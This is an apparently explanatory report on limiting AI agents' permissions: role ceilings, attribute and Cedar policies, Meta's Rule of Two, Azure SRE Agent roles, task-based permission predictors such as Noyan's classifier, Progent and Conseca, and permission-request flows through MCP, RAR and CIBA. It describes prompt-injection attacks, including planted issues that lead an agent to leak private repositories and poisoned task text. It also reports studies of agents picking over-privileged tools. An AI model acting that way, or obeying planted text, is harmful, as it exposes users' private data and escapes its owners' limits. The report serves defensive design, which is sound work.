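The build-fix grant shouldn't have allowed the agent to merge, but the agent's role doesn't allow merging, so the agent still can't do it. The payments library is a harder case because it may be causing the build failure. The agent's role includes the library because other engineers use the agent there. But Maya can't read the library, so she can't give her agent access to it, however many requests she approves. Either somebody has to give Maya access first, or a colleague who already has it has to take over the fix.

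The intersection lowers the risk of excess access because an unneeded permission in one set does no harm unless the other two sets also contain it. It also causes more refusals, since a needed permission missing from any one set is enough to block the action. The company therefore needs a good way to handle refusals.

The sets also need to intersect instead of adding up. A session gets the combined permissions of all its principal's roles, so a system that treated Maya and her agent as two roles of one principal would let them both merge into the main branch and read the payments library, which would defeat both limits.

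### What "fine-grained" can mean

Sandhu and colleagues observed that a permission can be as coarse as access to a whole subnetwork or as fine as access to one field of one record. Suppliers of agent software often describe their controls as fine-grained, which can refer to at least five different things:

- Tool: the agent can call "list issues" but not "merge pull request".
- Operation: it can read issues but not edit or close them, even if one tool does all three.
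- Resource: it can do this in the shop repository only.
- Argument: it can push code, but only to branches whose names begin with "agent/".
- Data returned: it receives the text of each issue without the reporter's email address.

A system can limit an agent's access by resource, data or operation, or by some combination of these. The "issues:read" scope, for instance, limits only the operation. Microsoft recommends using all three limits, with roles built around small tasks such as "Create a draft ticket" and separate roles for reading and writing.

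Even precise limits on operations and resources can fail to separate two roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a bank where tellers record deposits and accounting supervisors record corrections. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, so the bank has to control which procedure each role can run. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore assigned whole transactions to roles, with each transaction binding a program to the data it works on.

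Narrow tools allow more precise control over agents. A tool that only opens pull requests is easier to control than one that writes to any file. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands removes this precision, because the enforcement point checks only whether the tool is permitted, not what the command does. Useful limits must then apply to the credentials and files that the command can reach.

Limits on returned data are easy to neglect because reading seems harmless. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* documents a commercial platform that governs agents and their tools. On this platform, permission to read a secret, such as a password, reveals only its name and tags. But the built-in "Read only" template also covers transcripts, which contain full conversations with agents. An administrator who chose that template as the cautious option might give an auditor a lot of private material.

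### Why roles multiply

Expressing fine distinctions through roles can require a great many roles, a problem called role explosion. Suppose a hypothetical company has 6 kinds of job, 4 systems, 3 levels of access (read, write and administer) and 5 regions. A separate role for every combination would require 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 roles. Distinguishing ten kinds of agent task as well would raise the total to 3,600. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and that managing them was a formidable task.

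A session's permissions are the sum of what its roles allow, so the company can't get the same limits by instead defining 18 small roles, one for each job, system, level and region, and giving each person four of them. A "Europe" role would have to permit something on its own, and whatever it permitted would apply to all four systems. It couldn't restrict another role's write access to Europe.

Attribute-based access control uses rules that compare properties of the principal, the resource, the action and the circumstances, so one rule can allow write access when the user's region matches the resource's region. The company has to maintain the 18 attribute values and a handful of rules. In one of Redpanda's examples, a single rule lets everyone in the payments team call any tool on any MCP server with the tag "team=payments". When the team adds another server, it only has to tag the server.

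Relationship-based access control grants access according to how a principal and a resource are connected. Maya's agent could read an issue because Maya is in the team that owns the issue's repository. This suits code hosting well, because repositories and teams are already linked in this way. Redpanda includes a simple rule of this kind that lets users view, change and delete the agents they created.

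### What flexible rules cost in review

The drawback is that access becomes harder to review. If an auditor asks who can change the shop's code under RBAC, the administrator looks up which roles have that permission and who holds those roles. Sandhu and colleagues considered it essential to a role that its permissions be about as easy to find as its members. They contrasted roles with Unix groups, where anyone can list a group's members, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching the entire file system.

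With attribute rules, an administrator has to evaluate every rule for every principal, using the current attributes, to find out who has access. The answer may change when somebody edits a tag, so people who can edit tags can grant access, even if nobody thinks of them as administrators.

In Redpanda, an agent's credentials, kill switch and transcripts inherit the agent's tags. If a rule gives a team access to everything tagged "team=payments" without specifying a resource type or action, the team can also issue credentials for any agent with that tag and change its kill switch. Redpanda advises customers to check their existing rules for this mistake.

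A reasonable compromise is to keep a small number of roles and use attributes only to narrow them. For example, a rule might limit the build-fixer role to repositories owned by the user's team. An auditor can then treat the list of roles as an upper limit on access without knowing every tag. This would no longer hold if attribute rules could also add permissions.

### Default deny, and denials that override

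Once a company has several rules, they will sometimes conflict. Redpanda uses Cedar, a language for access policies in which each rule either permits or forbids something. Cedar refuses a request if any forbid rule matches it, even if a permit rule matches too. It also refuses any request that no permit rule matches, which is called default deny. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Default deny matters more when the list of tools keeps changing. The operator of an MCP server might add a tool that deletes repositories. If the policy allowed everything it didn't forbid, Maya's agent could use the new tool before anyone had considered whether it should.

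In Redpanda, a rule that permits a whole class of actions, such as every kind of "get", must specify a resource type. Otherwise, the rule would silently grant more access whenever Redpanda added new resource types. A rule that forbids a class of actions doesn't need to specify a type, because extending it to new types only removes access.

Giving denials priority lets a company set limits that later grants can't undo. Redpanda's platform comes with a rule that forbids every agent to issue or revoke credentials (including its own), create API keys or disarm a kill switch. Even if an administrator gave an agent very broad permissions, it still couldn't take these actions. Plain RBAC has no equivalent, because permissions in the model of Sandhu and colleagues only grant access, and any denial has to be written as a constraint.

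The disadvantage is that exceptions become awkward. If the company forbids all agents from touching production systems, it can't let one agent in by granting it a permission. It has to write the exception into the forbid itself. Badly written forbids can also block a lot of legitimate work. In Redpanda's system, a forbid that runs into an error refuses the request. A rule protecting agents tagged "confidential" could therefore block access to every agent without that tag, if the rule read the tag without first checking that it existed. Redpanda's software rejects a rule with that mistake when somebody tries to save it.

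### Permissions that are dangerous together

Rules like these are applied to one action at a time, so an agent can still do harm through a series of permitted actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, tickets and code. Each connection looks low-risk, but nobody approved everything the agent can do by combining them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simple limit on such combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

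- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule on a similar policy for Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, and on the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

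The Invariant Labs attack used all three properties. The agent read a stranger's issue (A), opened private repositories (B) and published what it found in a pull request (C). Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. For Maya's summary, C is the easiest to remove, since the agent only has to report back to her. For the build fix, the agent needs the private code and the ability to change it, so the company has to restrict A. Meta suggests doing this for an internal coding agent by filtering its sources by author. As with GitHub's Lockdown mode, the agent would then miss useful bug reports from outsiders.

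RBAC can express part of this rule. Sandhu and colleagues allow constraints that stop two roles from being active in the same session, so a company could keep a role with private data apart from one that can publish. Property A is more difficult because it isn't a permission. The permission to read issues is the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote them, and a session that has read the attacker's issue stays exposed to it until the agent starts again with an empty context. The enforcement point therefore has to know what the session has already read, much as dynamic separation of duty depends on who initiated the payment. (Tracking where each piece of data goes afterwards is a more precise method, and a more demanding one.)

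Meta allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, it could first browse the web with no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

The rule is useful because a developer can apply it by hand, but it is crude. Much depends on what counts as sensitive. A public repository contains nothing private, but customers may run its code, so an agent that reads strangers' issues and can merge changes there should count as having all three properties. The rule also permits an agent with only B and C, which can still delete a database by accident. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover such errors or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

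### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. Azure SRE Agent can investigate a fault and then repair it, for example by restarting a service. Its access control separately defines who can instruct the agent, who can approve its actions, and what the agent itself can access.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles for the people who work with the agent. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation listed three and did not include Author.

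| Role | Can | Cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | view conversations, logs and incidents | chat or request actions |
| Standard User | chat, request actions, manage scheduled tasks, connect code repositories | approve actions |
| Author | build custom agents, write plans for responding to incidents | chat or approve actions |
| Administrator | approve actions, change settings, delete resources | (no listed limit) |

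The agent has its own permissions, which it holds through a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for software. Microsoft's *Manage permissions* describes two permission levels. Reader, the default, gives read-only access, and Privileged lets the agent carry out approved actions directly. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before it acts.

Suppose an engineer with the Standard User role asks the agent to fix a configuration fault. The agent drafts a plan, but it can't carry the plan out until an Administrator approves it, and the engineer can't give that approval. Even after approval, each action requires an identity that has permission to perform it.

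An agent with only Reader access can ask an Administrator to authorise an operation, such as restarting a service, with his or her own credentials. Microsoft calls this on-behalf-of authorisation, and says the agent doesn't keep those permissions and goes back to its managed identity afterwards. This avoids giving the agent permanent power to restart services for an occasional repair. But it departs from the intersection rule, under which the agent's Reader role would have blocked the restart. The agent's own role doesn't limit what it can do during that operation, so a company that wants a firm limit would have to impose it in some other way.

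The roles also don't fully separate the people who request actions from the people who approve them. Administrators can do both, and Microsoft's list of roles includes no rule against approving one's own request. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, so in a small team one person may create the agent, request actions and approve them. Authors can create incident plans and Standard Users can create scheduled tasks, and each plan or task has its own run mode. A company should check whether these users can also use that setting to switch off the approval step.

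Microsoft also documents an inconsistency in the Author role. An Author gets an error when connecting a code repository through the web portal, but can connect it through Azure Resource Manager, the interface that scripts use to manage Azure. Microsoft calls the difference intentional but surprising, and advises against relying on it. Both routes check permissions, as complete mediation requires, but only the portal's check blocks the operation, so an administrator who tested the role only there would underestimate what it allows.

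### Lasting roles for changing tasks

The main argument for roles is that they change slowly. Sandhu and colleagues point out that an organisation's activities usually change less often than its people or its permissions. *Role Based Access Control*, a NIST FAQ, makes the same argument and concludes that roles simplify management and review. An owner can read a list of ten roles once a quarter and notice one that looks wrong, which nobody can do with thousands of separate grants.

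This argument is weaker for agents, because their tasks change much faster than their roles do. A role broad enough for both of Maya's requests would let the agent change code while reading strangers' bug reports. Sandhu and colleagues considered controlling sequences of operations to be outside the scope of RBAC, though they thought other controls could be built on top of it.

The best approach is to use the role as an upper limit and let task grants vary within it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original model allows this, because under its third rule a principal can act "only if" its role authorises the action. The role's authorisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a trainee holds the supervisor role but may use only some of its transactions. An agent with a broad role and a narrow task grant is similarly restricted.

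*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes limiting tools by both step and role for agents that write a plan before acting. Each step of the plan specifies the tools it needs, and the agent gets only those tools for that step. The role sets an outer limit, so an agent with the role DataReader can't write files or send messages, even if a faulty or manipulated plan calls for it. This is a design, not an experiment, and the paper notes that CrewAI, an agent framework it covers, had task-level limits but no such roles.

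A ceiling is a weak control by itself. It has to allow everything the agent might legitimately need across all its tasks, so most of what it allows is excess for any single task. It is useful because it blocks some actions in every task. Maya's agent can never merge into the main branch, read payroll or issue itself credentials, and the company can confirm this by reading one short role definition, without examining how anyone chose the grant for a particular task.

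## Can the permissions be worked out from the task?

A ceiling doesn't settle who chooses the narrower grant for each task. Maya could list the permissions herself, but she would soon tire of it and tick everything. Her request offers another way, because it arrives as text before the agent has done anything. "Summarise the open issues in the shop repository" already names an operation and a resource, so a separate program could predict the permissions from it:

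1. Maya types her request, and the system that launches agents sends it to the predictor.
2. The predictor returns the permissions it expects the task to need.
3. The system removes any that fall outside the role's ceiling.
4. The authorisation server issues credentials for the rest, and only then does the agent start.

The predictor has to be a trusted component outside the agent, for the same reason that the agent can't choose its own active roles. The scheme is attractive because nobody can misuse a credential the company never issued, however capable the agent is.

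### Noyan's classifier

Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies settled for roles because setting up a person's access again for every task took too much time and coordination. For an agent, a small model can decide which permissions a task needs in a fraction of a second, and the paper measures how well this works.

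The 600 tasks come from a workshop paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model generated them for an invented company with six departments, including engineering and finance. Each task is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of 15 that include reading a database, sending external email and making web requests. An independent expert relabelled tasks and agreed almost completely with the original labels. Noyan trained the predictor on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

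The predictor is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training it took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. For each task, it gives each of 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1. In the standard setting, the system grants a high-risk permission if its score is at least 0.7, a medium-risk one at 0.5 and a low-risk one at 0.3.

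Noyan compared RoBERTa-large with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that was given the list of permissions and six worked examples. The baseline was a simple word-frequency method.

| Predictor | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant | Excess risk per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |

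The last column adds up the unneeded permissions in an average task, counting 3 for a high-risk permission, 2 for a medium-risk one and 1 for a low-risk one.

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because an over-grant gives an attacker something to use, while an under-grant only delays the work. That is reasonable, but a company where one task in five stalls will probably loosen or remove the gate. Even at its most permissive setting, RoBERTa-large under-granted 16% of tasks, and its excess risk rose to 0.97. Claude Haiku got down to 10%, with an excess risk of 2.88.

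Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 kinds) had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. The closest attempt replaced the classifier with a fixed list of allowed cases for external email. This brought precision to 0.94, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

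Noyan mostly blames the list of permissions. The permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive data, and it alone caused a third of the excess risk. Splitting it in two should reduce that risk. It is less clear that finer permissions would reduce the under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions. With a longer list, the classifier would also have to make more decisions and could make more mistakes.

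### Why 84.4% overstates the benefit

The paper's headline result is that the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the company's risk-weighted exposure, while the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. The starting point is an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. Four of them are high-risk, eight medium and three low, so their total weight is 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The measure is then:

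share removed = (31 − weight of the permissions granted) ÷ 31

This formula doesn't account for what the task needed. A system that refused everything would score 100%, and removing a needed permission raises the score as much as removing a useless one. Noyan acknowledges this and advises reading the score together with the under-grant rate.

The paper's score can rise when the system makes more mistakes. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised its score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but only because the ceiling removed a permission from each of two tasks that needed it. The share of tasks missing a needed permission rose from 21% to 23%.

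The other figures in the paper also imply that a perfect classifier, which granted exactly what each task needed, could score no more than about 85%. It might score less than the flawed one, depending on how risky the wrongly withheld permissions were. So the 84.4% score is a very poor measure of how close the system is to working properly, and the under-grant and over-grant rates are much better ones.

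The starting point also makes the system look better than it is, since few companies would give the legal department's agent every permission engineering has. Noyan treats the role ceiling as the realistic baseline, and the classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that the ceiling left. The classifier seems good at removing excess permissions, but doing so breaks about a fifth of the tasks.

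It is hard to say how far this would carry over to a real company. With only 100 test tasks, the 21% under-grant rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The training and test tasks also come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have partly memorised what each department usually does. Noyan suggests checking this by leaving one department out of the training.

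### Banning combinations of permissions

A further layer of the system removes a permission if combining it with another the agent would hold makes it dangerous. For example, one rule removes permission to make web requests from any agent that can read a database, because an agent with both permissions could send company data out. The data and analytics department is exempt because the company's policy says its analysts need both.

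With the classifier in place, the three rules of this kind never applied to a test task, so the score stayed at 84.4%. Noyan also tested the rules with the classifier switched off, as if an attacker had bypassed it. In that test, the rules cut the weight of three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% and didn't reduce the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics.

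Nearly all of this disruption was unnecessary, because 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would never have used both permissions in a banned pair. A department's ceiling often contains both when the task uses only one. Noyan therefore recommends checking combinations while the agent works, and blocking the second permission only if the agent has already used the first. This seems right, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

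### Progent's limits on arguments

A permission such as "send external email" doesn't limit who receives the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. For Maya's summary, a Progent rule could allow the agent to call "list issues" only on the shop's repository. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

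Progent can also change the rules during a task. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the system applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that P′ allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any policy that would allow even one new call needs approval, including a policy that removes other calls at the same time. In the experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval.

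Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The initial rules alone cut this to 2.5%, and the full system cut it to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

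A cruder method, similar to Noyan's, asked a language model which tools the task needed and removed the others, ignoring the tools' arguments. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through, because it could only remove a tool completely or allow every use of it.

However, the AgentDojo results don't show that Progent grants only the minimum permissions. The researchers allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the benchmark mainly tested whether Progent could stop harmful actions such as payments and messages, not how much unnecessary reading it would prevent. Progent also applies its rules the same way every time, including any mistaken ones, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

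### Conseca's trusted context

The permissions often can't be worked out from the request alone. If Maya asks an agent to email "the payments team", a predictor can't limit the recipients without knowing who is in the team. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which gives a language model the request along with context that a developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this context included the user's name, the date, email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files.

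The model writes a policy for the task and gives a human-readable reason for each rule. In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send email from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. The rules are text patterns, which are easy to get slightly wrong. The sender pattern searches for "alice", so it would also accept "malice".

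Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 tasks on a simulated computer, five times each. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prevented only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prevented all changes.

They then planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where forwarding was arguably what the user wanted. A fixed policy could not have allowed forwarding for that task and blocked it for the others. But this was one planted email in a small test, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

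### Finding the smallest set of scopes

Progent and Conseca both use a language model to write the rules. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* that relying on a language model to confine an agent gives no rigorous guarantee, while writing policies by hand takes security expertise. MiniScope instead reconstructs a hierarchy from the OAuth scopes that applications already publish, placing one scope above another if it permits everything the lower one does. It then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to compute the minimal set of scopes that covers every tool call in the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve the result.

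The result is only as good as the definition of "smallest." Suppose one scope lets an agent read issues and wiki pages, and another lets it read issues and build logs. Either is enough for Maya's summary, but neither contains the other, so you can't tell from the hierarchy which is narrower. MiniScope chooses between them by giving each scope a weight, so somebody has to decide whether wiki pages or build logs matter more.

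*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its minimum set of permissions is the only one. Where Google's documentation lists several scopes for an operation, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. A task can therefore have more than one minimum set, and a predictor scored against a single correct answer may lose points for choosing an equally narrow one.

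### Task slices and step-by-step filtering

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), replaces scopes with "slices", which are specific operations and values derived from the user's task. It authorises only these, so a task might permit paying one bill to one company, where a scope would permit every bank transfer. PAuth reportedly allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, both on AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of the OpenClaw agent.

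The perfect score is impressive, but it comes from the system's own developers, and benchmark tasks tend to be more precise than the requests people type at work. Surapani and colleagues warn that task slices can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can widen them.

AgenTRIM examines an agent's tools before deployment to establish what each one can do, then filters the available tools at every step of the task. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo too. For the build fix, such a filter could offer only reading tools while the agent looks for the fault and add a writing tool once it starts the repair. The agent would then hold fewer permissions at any moment than under a single grant for the whole task. But the filter must make many more predictions, and the later ones may depend on text the agent has read during the task.

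Noyan measured agreement with labelled permissions, Shi and colleagues measured attacks stopped, and Tsai and Bagdasarian measured tasks completed, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems. Only Noyan's study shows directly how often a predictor grants too much or too little, and its results are the least favourable.

### Why not let the agent choose?

The 544-scenario test that Parkinson and colleagues cite is evidence against relying on a simpler approach, which is to give the agent a wide choice of tools and instruct it to use the narrowest one that works. The test, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), gave each agent a task and six simulated tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two language models and then human reviewers had checked that any of the six could do the job. For a question about a calendar, for instance, an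 agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open emails and files.

The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors such as dropped connections, and the agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the low-privilege ones. Six of the 11 agents exceeded 30% on this measure. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

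The errors account for much of this. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool only five times, but turned to one 13 times after one low-privilege tool had failed and 35 times after two had. The rates therefore describe agents under deliberate pressure in a simulation, and don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. Real tools do fail, though, and an agent with narrow permissions will also be refused access. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a refusal has the same effect as a dropped connection.

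General safety training didn't fix the behaviour. One such method made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to carry out harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

It also helps to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Showing each tool's privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the privilege information mainly made the agent try the ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, but the best combination completed only 51.1%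 of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

These measures take little effort and are worth having, but they don't replace withholding the powerful tool. They also make excess permissions look more serious, because an agent may well use a permission it doesn't need without any attacker's encouragement.

### When the task text is vague or poisoned

The main objection to predicting permissions is that the request may not contain enough information. Maya's request to fix the failing build doesn't mention the payments library, and she may not know that the library is involved. Tsai and Bagdasarian give a harder example, in which a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Those tasks can't be worked out from the request alone. A predictor must either grant broad permissions in case the agent needs them or grant narrow ones and let the agent get stuck. Shi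 and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the minimum.

This weakens one of Noyan's more optimistic arguments, that the classifier doesn't need to improve as agents do because it reads the task and doesn't have to judge the agent's reasoning. More capable agents will probably get longer and less specific assignments, and the permissions those assignments need are harder to predict from a sentence.

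Manipulated task descriptions are a separate problem, and Noyan concedes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". It can't detect when a task is illegitimate, so if an attacker's description calls for database access and external email, a good classifier will grant both. Every task in the dataset was legitimate, so the study doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

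Progent and Conseca assume that the user is honest and reduce the danger by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the first policy. That would have worked well against the Invariant Labs attack, where the agent encountered the planted instructions only after it had started. A predictor given only the owner's request would have had no reason to grant access to the private repositories, provided its permissions distinguished between repositories.

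Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on Progent's later policy updates, using planted text that told the model to allow more tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though the experiment approved every expansion automatically. But the first policy always came from an honest request.

The assumption of an honest request fails when someone else supplies the task text, even though the text looks like an ordinary request. The company's nightly agent might take its task from the title of a new issue, which any stranger can write. Maya might paste in an issue and ask the agent to deal with it. Or her agent might read a planted issue and then write a task description for a sub-agent, so that the predictor receives the attacker's request in the agent's own words.

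A company can limit the damage by recording where each part of a task description came from and letting only text from an authorised person justify a high-risk permission. If this fails, the role ceiling still restricts what the agent can be granted, but only loosely. In Noyan's test, the ceilings left 72.1% of the weighted exposure in place, and a completely fooled classifier could grant all the permissions behind it.

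When a request is vague, granting too few permissions is safer than granting too many. If the build fix turns out to need another permission, the agent will be refused and can ask for it. By then, there is usually a specific action to consider instead of a guess.

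## How should an agent ask for more access?

Suppose the predictor was cautious about Maya's build fix and let the agent only read the shop's code and build logs. The agent finds the fault, a wrong version number in a configuration file, and tries to push a correction to a new branch. The enforcement point refuses the call. The agent can now give up, look for another way to do the job, or file a permission request. (People also call this "escalation", which is easily confused with privilege escalation, an attack that gains access without authorisation.)

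### What the request contains

A useful request has seven fields, and the agent needs to write only two of them.

| Field | Value for the build fix | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | coding-agent | the actor in the delegated token |
| User | maya | the subject in the delegated token |
| Task | fix the failing build | the record made when Maya started the task |
| Operation | push to a new branch | the refused call |
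| Resource | the shop repository | the refused call |
| Duration | 20 minutes | the agent, up to a limit set by policy |
| Reason | "A version number in the configuration is wrong" | the agent |

The product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a similar record in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His example is an assistant that files access requests for employees. The workflow uses system identifiers, because display names can change, and shows the employee exactly what it will submit. Each confirmation covers one request for one resource, so a different resource or level of access needs a new one. If the system saves the request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

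### Approval, lease and return

An approver can grant the request, grant less (for example, ten minutes instead of twenty), refuse it, or pass it to someone with more authority. If nobody answers before the request expires, the agent should treat that as a refusal. A refusal should include the reason, since retrying makes sense after a dropped connection but is pointless if the agent's role rules out the action.

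Because circumstances can change between the request and the approval, a separate provisioning service in Vuppala's design checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the resource. It takes the approved details from the workflow record, not from the agent. Afterwards, the assistant checks that the employee can open the resource, since a missing licence can still block her.

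Maya's agent then receives a lease that lets it push to the shop repository for 20 minutes. The lease ends when the time runs out, the agent gives the permission back, or somebody revokes it. The agent then returns to its starting permissions and can only read. Companies already give human administrators temporary access like this, called just-in-time access.

Some platforms already provide part of this. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. A 20-minute lease would need either revocation checks during use or a proxy that stops forwarding the agent's calls when the lease ends.

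Leases suit write access better than read access. An attacker who takes over the agent after a write lease ends can't push anything, but one who takes it over during a read lease can copy a whole repository in seconds.

### What MCP does after a refusal

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version dated 28 July 2026, sets out a "step-up" flow for an agent whose token lacks a scope:

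1. The MCP server refuses the call with the error "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes the call needs.
2. The agent's application adds these to the scopes it has already requested.
3. It sends Maya through authorisation again for the combined set.
4. It retries the call, at most a few times, and then treats the refusal as permanent.

The server should list every scope the call needs in one response, so that Maya doesn't have to approve the missing scopes one at a time. An agent that isn't acting for a user may request the missing scopes or stop.

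The second step conflicts with least privilege because the application keeps asking for its old scopes as well as the new ones. The agent's access therefore grows with every step-up, and nothing in the flow reduces it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, attributes this to long tasks that span several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives. Keeping the old scopes saves Maya from approving them twice, but a company that wants leases has to add them itself, in its authorisation server.

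The term "step-up" can also be confusing, because elsewhere it often means checking again that the user is present. In an example from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, an agent calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the call goes through without a check that she is still present.

Applications don't always implement the flow either. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that it offered no way to approve a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out completely and go through consent again.

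### Naming one action on one repository

Maya's agent can name the repository with a Rich Authorization Request, in the format that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396. It could send this, using a request type that the company has defined:

```
[{
  "type": "code_repository",
  "actions": ["push_new_branch"],
  "locations": ["https://git.company.example/"],
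  "identifier": "shop"
}]
```

A single object requests every combination of the values it lists. If it lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it requests all four combinations. An application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

The standard's common fields don't include a duration or a reason, but the company can add both to its own request type. The authorisation server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so an agent can't invent one. Maya can approve less than the agent asked for, and the server returns the details she granted.

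However, there is no standard way to tell which of two such requests would grant more access. For example, "write" may include reading in one API but not in another. A company therefore needs separate comparison rules for each request type to check automatically whether a request exceeds the agent's ceiling.

The standard also doesn't end a lease automatically. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that an application can ask for a new token with fewer permissions, but this leaves the user's earlier authorisation unchanged. The agent could later ask for the broader token again, so the server has to end the authorisation as well as the token.

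RFC 9396 also lacks a standard way to report which repository or action is missing when a request is refused, whereas MCP's response lists the missing scopes. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error that includes instructions for fixing the request. It is an individual draft from June 2026, so for now the agent's application has to know in advance how to write the request.

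### Reaching Maya on her phone

If Maya is at lunch when the agent gets stuck, a consent screen on her laptop is no use. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application start an approval that the user completes on another device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the final version of its core specification:

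1. The agent's application sends the request directly to the identity provider, with an identifier for Maya. It can include a Rich Authorization Request.
2. The identity provider immediately returns a request number and an expiry time, then contacts Maya's phone.
3. Maya authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. The application collects the token. It can keep asking for it (every five seconds by default), wait for a notification, or have the identity provider send the token directly.

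The application can include a short "binding message", which appears on both devices so that Maya can match the prompt to the request. A random code works well for this, but a sentence written by the agent would give a manipulated agent another chance to mislead her.

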